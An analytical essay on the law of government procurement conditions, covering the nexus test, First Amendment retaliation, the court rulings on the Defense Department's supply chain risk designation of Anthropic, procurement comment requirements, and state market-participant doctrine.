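A supplier that objects to a procurement condition can ask a court to block it rather than wait for a new president to remove it. The supplier can argue that the president lacked authority to impose the condition, that officials skipped a required step, or that they were punishing the supplier for its opinions.

The government starts with an advantage when its purchasing terms are challenged in court. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies challenged minimum wages that the labor secretary had set under the Walsh-Healey Act. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, reasoning that the government, like a private business, can choose its suppliers and the terms on which it buys. Many later cases have depended on whether the government was acting like a private business.

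### What the 1949 act allows

A president who sets a contract condition without specific instructions from Congress usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed it to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. The act lets the president set policies he "considers necessary" to carry it out, but it doesn't specify the limits of those policies.

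In 1978, President Carter tested the limits of a president's power to make policy by contract. With inflation at about 9%, he asked companies to keep pay raises to 7% a year and to restrain their prices. The program was voluntary, but he ordered agencies to withhold contracts above $5 million from companies that did not comply. Unions sued, arguing that Carter was imposing wage controls that Congress had never authorized.

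In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" between Carter's limits and economical purchasing, since companies that held down their prices would charge the government less. The government might sometimes have to reject the lowest bidder for breaking the limits, but the court accepted that slower inflation would save money over time. It also warned that its ruling did not give the president unlimited power.

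The nexus test has been fairly easy to pass. In 2003 the same court upheld an order by President George W. Bush that made contractors post notices about workers' right not to join a union. The court admitted that the link to efficiency might seem "attenuated."

A president also cannot use the 1949 act to override another statute. In 1995, President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, which federal labor law allowed them to do. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). Judge Silberman wrote that Clinton was regulating rather than buying, because the order would have changed how federal contractors, which employed about 22% of American workers, dealt with strikes. Few federal statutes govern AI, so an AI order is less likely to conflict with one.

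The courts became less predictable in the 2020s. In September 2021, President Biden ordered contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, on the theory that healthy workers miss fewer days. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the act covers the efficiency of the government's own purchasing and does not extend to the health of its suppliers' employees. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that Biden's theory would also let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight. It also applied the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to delegate a decision of vast economic and political importance.

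Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors divided the courts again. The Tenth Circuit upheld it against a challenge from Colorado rafting companies, which needed federal permits to run trips on public land. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it, holding that economy and efficiency are only the act's stated purpose and that a statement of purpose gives the president no power by itself.

| Appeals court | Vaccine order | 2021 wage order |
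|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Blocked, December 2022 | Upheld, February 2025 |
| Sixth Circuit | Blocked, January 2023 | No ruling |
| Ninth Circuit | Upheld, April 2023, but the court later vacated the ruling as moot | Found unlawful, November 2024 |
| Tenth Circuit | No ruling | Upheld, April 2024 |
| Eleventh Circuit | Blocked, August 2022 | No ruling |

The Fifth and Ninth Circuits each accepted one order and rejected the other. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that telling a company what to pay is different from telling its employees to get a medical treatment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the rafting companies' appeal in January 2025, and Trump revoked the wage order two months later, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

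Most of the AI conditions so far would probably pass the nexus test, because an agency gets better value from a model that answers accurately and a supplier that protects the agency's data. The Ninth Circuit's wage ruling is a greater threat to these conditions, because under it a president would need to find support for them in a more specific part of the act. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading American AI developers are based.

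A broad safety condition would be harder to defend. Suppose a president ordered agencies to buy only from developers that tested whether any of their models could help with biological weapons. Government lawyers could cite *Kahn*, since Carter's limits also applied to a contractor's private business. But an attack planned with a model that no agency had bought would have little to do with the cost of government purchasing, and judges who rejected the vaccine order would probably reject this one too. An order to protect the weights of models that agencies use would be easier to defend, because a thief with a copy could search it for weaknesses and exploit them against the agency. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the condition into law.

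Presidents seem to draft with this test in mind. In his 2026 order against contractors' diversity programs, Trump argues that such programs raise the government's costs. He would have had little reason to emphasize costs if the order only had to be popular.

### Punishing a supplier for its views

The First Amendment limits what the government can do even when it is only a customer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas said county officials had ended his contract because he kept criticizing them. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects contractors from such retaliation. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer, and the government can win by showing it would have ended the contract anyway.

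The government can specify what it is paying for, including speech, but it has less power over what a recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that Congress could decide which activities to fund but could not use the money to dictate a group's beliefs.

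That case concerned grants, but similar reasoning would help in assessing the Unbiased AI Principles. An agency can ask for a neutral chatbot for its own staff, much as it can ask for a neutral pamphlet. Its legal position would be much weaker if it refused to buy because officials disliked what the developer's commercial chatbot or chief executive said.

### The California ruling

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes after it refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, and the company had to challenge the exclusions in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

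Lin accepted that the Defense Department could choose another AI supplier. But Trump had also ordered agencies with no role in defense to stop using Claude, and Hegseth had announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Lin called this "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power," so the government could not claim the extra freedom it has as a customer. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the government could claim that freedom.

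The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found otherwise, partly because Emil Michael wrote in his memorandum justifying the designation that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department had also accepted Anthropic's usage limits for two years, and there was no record of a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. At the hearing, Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

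Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. A response could have changed the outcome, because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could interfere with Claude during an operation.

The designation Lin reviewed relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the statute after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive. Lin concluded that the statute covers covert attacks and does not apply to a supplier that openly refuses a contract term.

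Hegseth had skipped several of the statute's safeguards as well. He was supposed to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters to them discussed neither. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

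The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the government's lawyers had already described the designation much more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

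Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he lacked authority to issue the directive. Thayer, who supported the government in the other case, agreed with Lin that the phrase "national security" should not end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

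### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in its review of Hegseth's other designation, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which Congress passed in 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

In April, the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was under way. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

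Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he disagreed about why the department had acted. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the department had still given it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when he gave his final refusal, so Katsas concluded that it had acted because of the refusal.

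Amodei refused in a public statement, so the refusal and the criticism came together, and their timing can't settle this disagreement. Katsas has the better argument about why the department wanted to stop using Claude, since the department had put up with Anthropic's opinions for years. But a contract dispute does not explain why civilian agencies also had to drop Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Only Lin was reviewing those broader measures, so the two rulings conflict less than their language suggests.

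The judges also differed over an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas thought the question had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the department, before it took any action, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay for an urgent national security reason. Katsas was satisfied that Anthropic had received due process because the department had promptly told the company what it had done and why, and then let it contest the decision. Lin had seen no urgency and cited the D.C. Circuit's own August decision that the department should have warned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labeling it a "Chinese military company."

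### Whether a supply chain risk needs bad intent

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person," not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind.

Katsas found no such limit in the text. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains his reasoning. He took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, and neither requires a bad motive. For him, Claude's trained refusals of some government requests were enough, because the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

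Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She thought Hegseth had no authority under the statute, so she did not need to reach the First Amendment. In her view, Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty."

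Each side can find support in the wording. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, which suggests the others don't require malice. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the items before it, and insisting on a contract term is not much like sabotage. The words "any person" don't resolve the question, since they describe who might pose a risk, not what that person must do to pose one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law support the opposite reading.

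Henderson's reading seems more convincing than the majority's. The majority has a practical point, since a commander whose software refuses an order is no better off if the supplier meant well. But every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's definition the secretary could probably call any of them a supply chain risk. He would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work, but courts are reluctant to question such findings about national security. A developer that strengthened its model's refusals to satisfy one agency could give another agency grounds to exclude it.

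On October 13, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by all the D.C. Circuit's judges, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse predicted that they would agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

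In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so the government would have to appeal the August judgment to get that judgment reversed.

For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it. Other agencies do not have to follow Trump's ban, though they can still stop buying from Anthropic for ordinary reasons.

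### Who gets to comment

The general law on federal rulemaking requires agencies to take public comments but exempts contracts. Congress filled much of that gap with 41 U.S.C. 1707, which requires agencies to publish significant procurement policies. The public normally gets at least 30 days to comment, and the policy can't take effect until 60 days after publication. If the matter is urgent, an agency can skip the wait, but the policy is then temporary and the agency must still take comments.

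The vaccine order showed how weak this protection can be. Biden signed it on September 9, 2021, and three weeks later the FAR Council sent agencies a model clause to adopt by class deviation. Opponents sued, partly over the missing comment period. In November, after those suits, the White House budget office reissued its main finding, declared the matter urgent and invited comments. The courts that blocked the mandate did so mainly because they found that Biden lacked the authority to impose it, a problem that a comment period could not have fixed.

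The statute doesn't mention class deviations, but GSA's AI clause affects suppliers enough that the duty to publish probably applies to it. GSA has a reasonable defense, since it took comments on the June draft, but it then changed the draft a good deal and gave suppliers no chance to comment on the final wording.

| Condition | Could the public comment before it took effect? | Could the public comment before it was dropped or changed? |
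|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Yes, on two drafts | Still in force, with a formal rulemaking planned |
| Outside assessment under CMMC | Yes, in formal rulemakings | No, the department asked for views after suspending it |
| 2021 contractor minimum wage | Yes, on the Labor Department's rule but not on the order | No |
| 2026 clause against diversity programs | No, the FAR Council issued it three weeks after the order | Still in force |
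| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | No | No, though OpenAI announced new terms after public protests |

GSA's record on public comment looks good. It made large changes in response to comments, even though it had less time than the Defense Department, which spent nearly two years on its CMMC rules before the program started. But most comments came from suppliers and their associations. A few civil liberties groups took part, while people whose benefits or visas might depend on an agency's AI had little say.

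The public can also be asked to comment only after the main decision has been made. Employers could comment on how the Labor Department should apply the $15 wage, but Biden had already chosen the figure. Likewise, comments on GSA's clause could not change the White House memorandum on the Unbiased AI Principles.

Hegseth's instruction to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract had no comment period. It looks like the kind of policy for which Congress meant to require one by statute, because it covers a whole class of contracts and forces suppliers to change their terms. The department could answer that it was only telling its own negotiators what to ask for. An agency can also avoid the statute by negotiating the same term with one company after another, because the statute does not cover the terms of a single contract.

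Outsiders have trouble finding out what the parties to a government AI contract agreed to. Anyone can request a contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but an agency can withhold classified material and a company's confidential business information. Congress could require agencies to publish the usage limits in their AI contracts, with exceptions for operational secrets. People could then object to the terms before agencies copy them into new contracts, though the public would still have no vote on them.

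### When a state is only a buyer

States face a different limit, because federal law overrides conflicting state regulation. A state can often avoid that problem when it acts as a "market participant," buying or selling like anyone else. It is hard to tell when a state is really doing that.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Wisconsin's three-year ban on buying from companies that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The ban had nothing to do with the quality or price of the companies' goods. Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish lawbreakers, a job Congress had left to a federal board.

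The Court reached the opposite result in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993). A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbor under a court order and had to avoid delays, so it made every contractor accept a labor agreement that ruled out strikes for ten years. Private developers make similar agreements on large projects. The Court unanimously allowed the requirement because the agency wanted the work done on time and was not trying to change labor relations anywhere else.

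Lower courts have drawn a rough test from these cases. They ask whether the condition serves the government's own needs as a customer, as a private buyer's terms would, and whether it is too narrow to look like a general policy. The test allows some conditions that pursue public goals. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that California could direct state and local bodies around Los Angeles to buy cleaner vehicles, even though federal law mostly bars states from setting their own vehicle emission standards.

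Courts can still strike down a state's purchasing rule if it interferes with federal policy. Massachusetts once penalized companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it undermined the president's control over federal sanctions. A state that refused to buy AI from companies with ties to a particular foreign country could face the same objection.

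The conditions states place on AI purchases are fairly safe unless Congress overrides state AI rules. If Congress does so but exempts procurement, courts will have to decide which conditions count as procurement, probably by looking to *Gould* and *Boston Harbor*. San José's fact sheet would almost certainly qualify, since any careful buyer would ask how accurate a product is. A certification covering a developer's conduct toward all its customers would be much harder to defend.

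California's idea of barring companies found by a court to have unlawfully undermined civil liberties looks a lot like Wisconsin's ban. The state could reply that *Gould* depended on the unusually wide reach of federal labor law, and that Congress has left states much more room on privacy. It could also argue that a company with a history of misusing personal data is a poor choice to hold the state's records, a reason a private buyer might give.

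The conditions that are easiest to defend as purchasing decisions rather than regulation are the least likely to change what a developer sells to other customers. A state that wants wider influence has to be careful how it explains its conditions. Newsom presented his order as a way to influence the market, and a lawyer challenging California's conditions would probably quote him.
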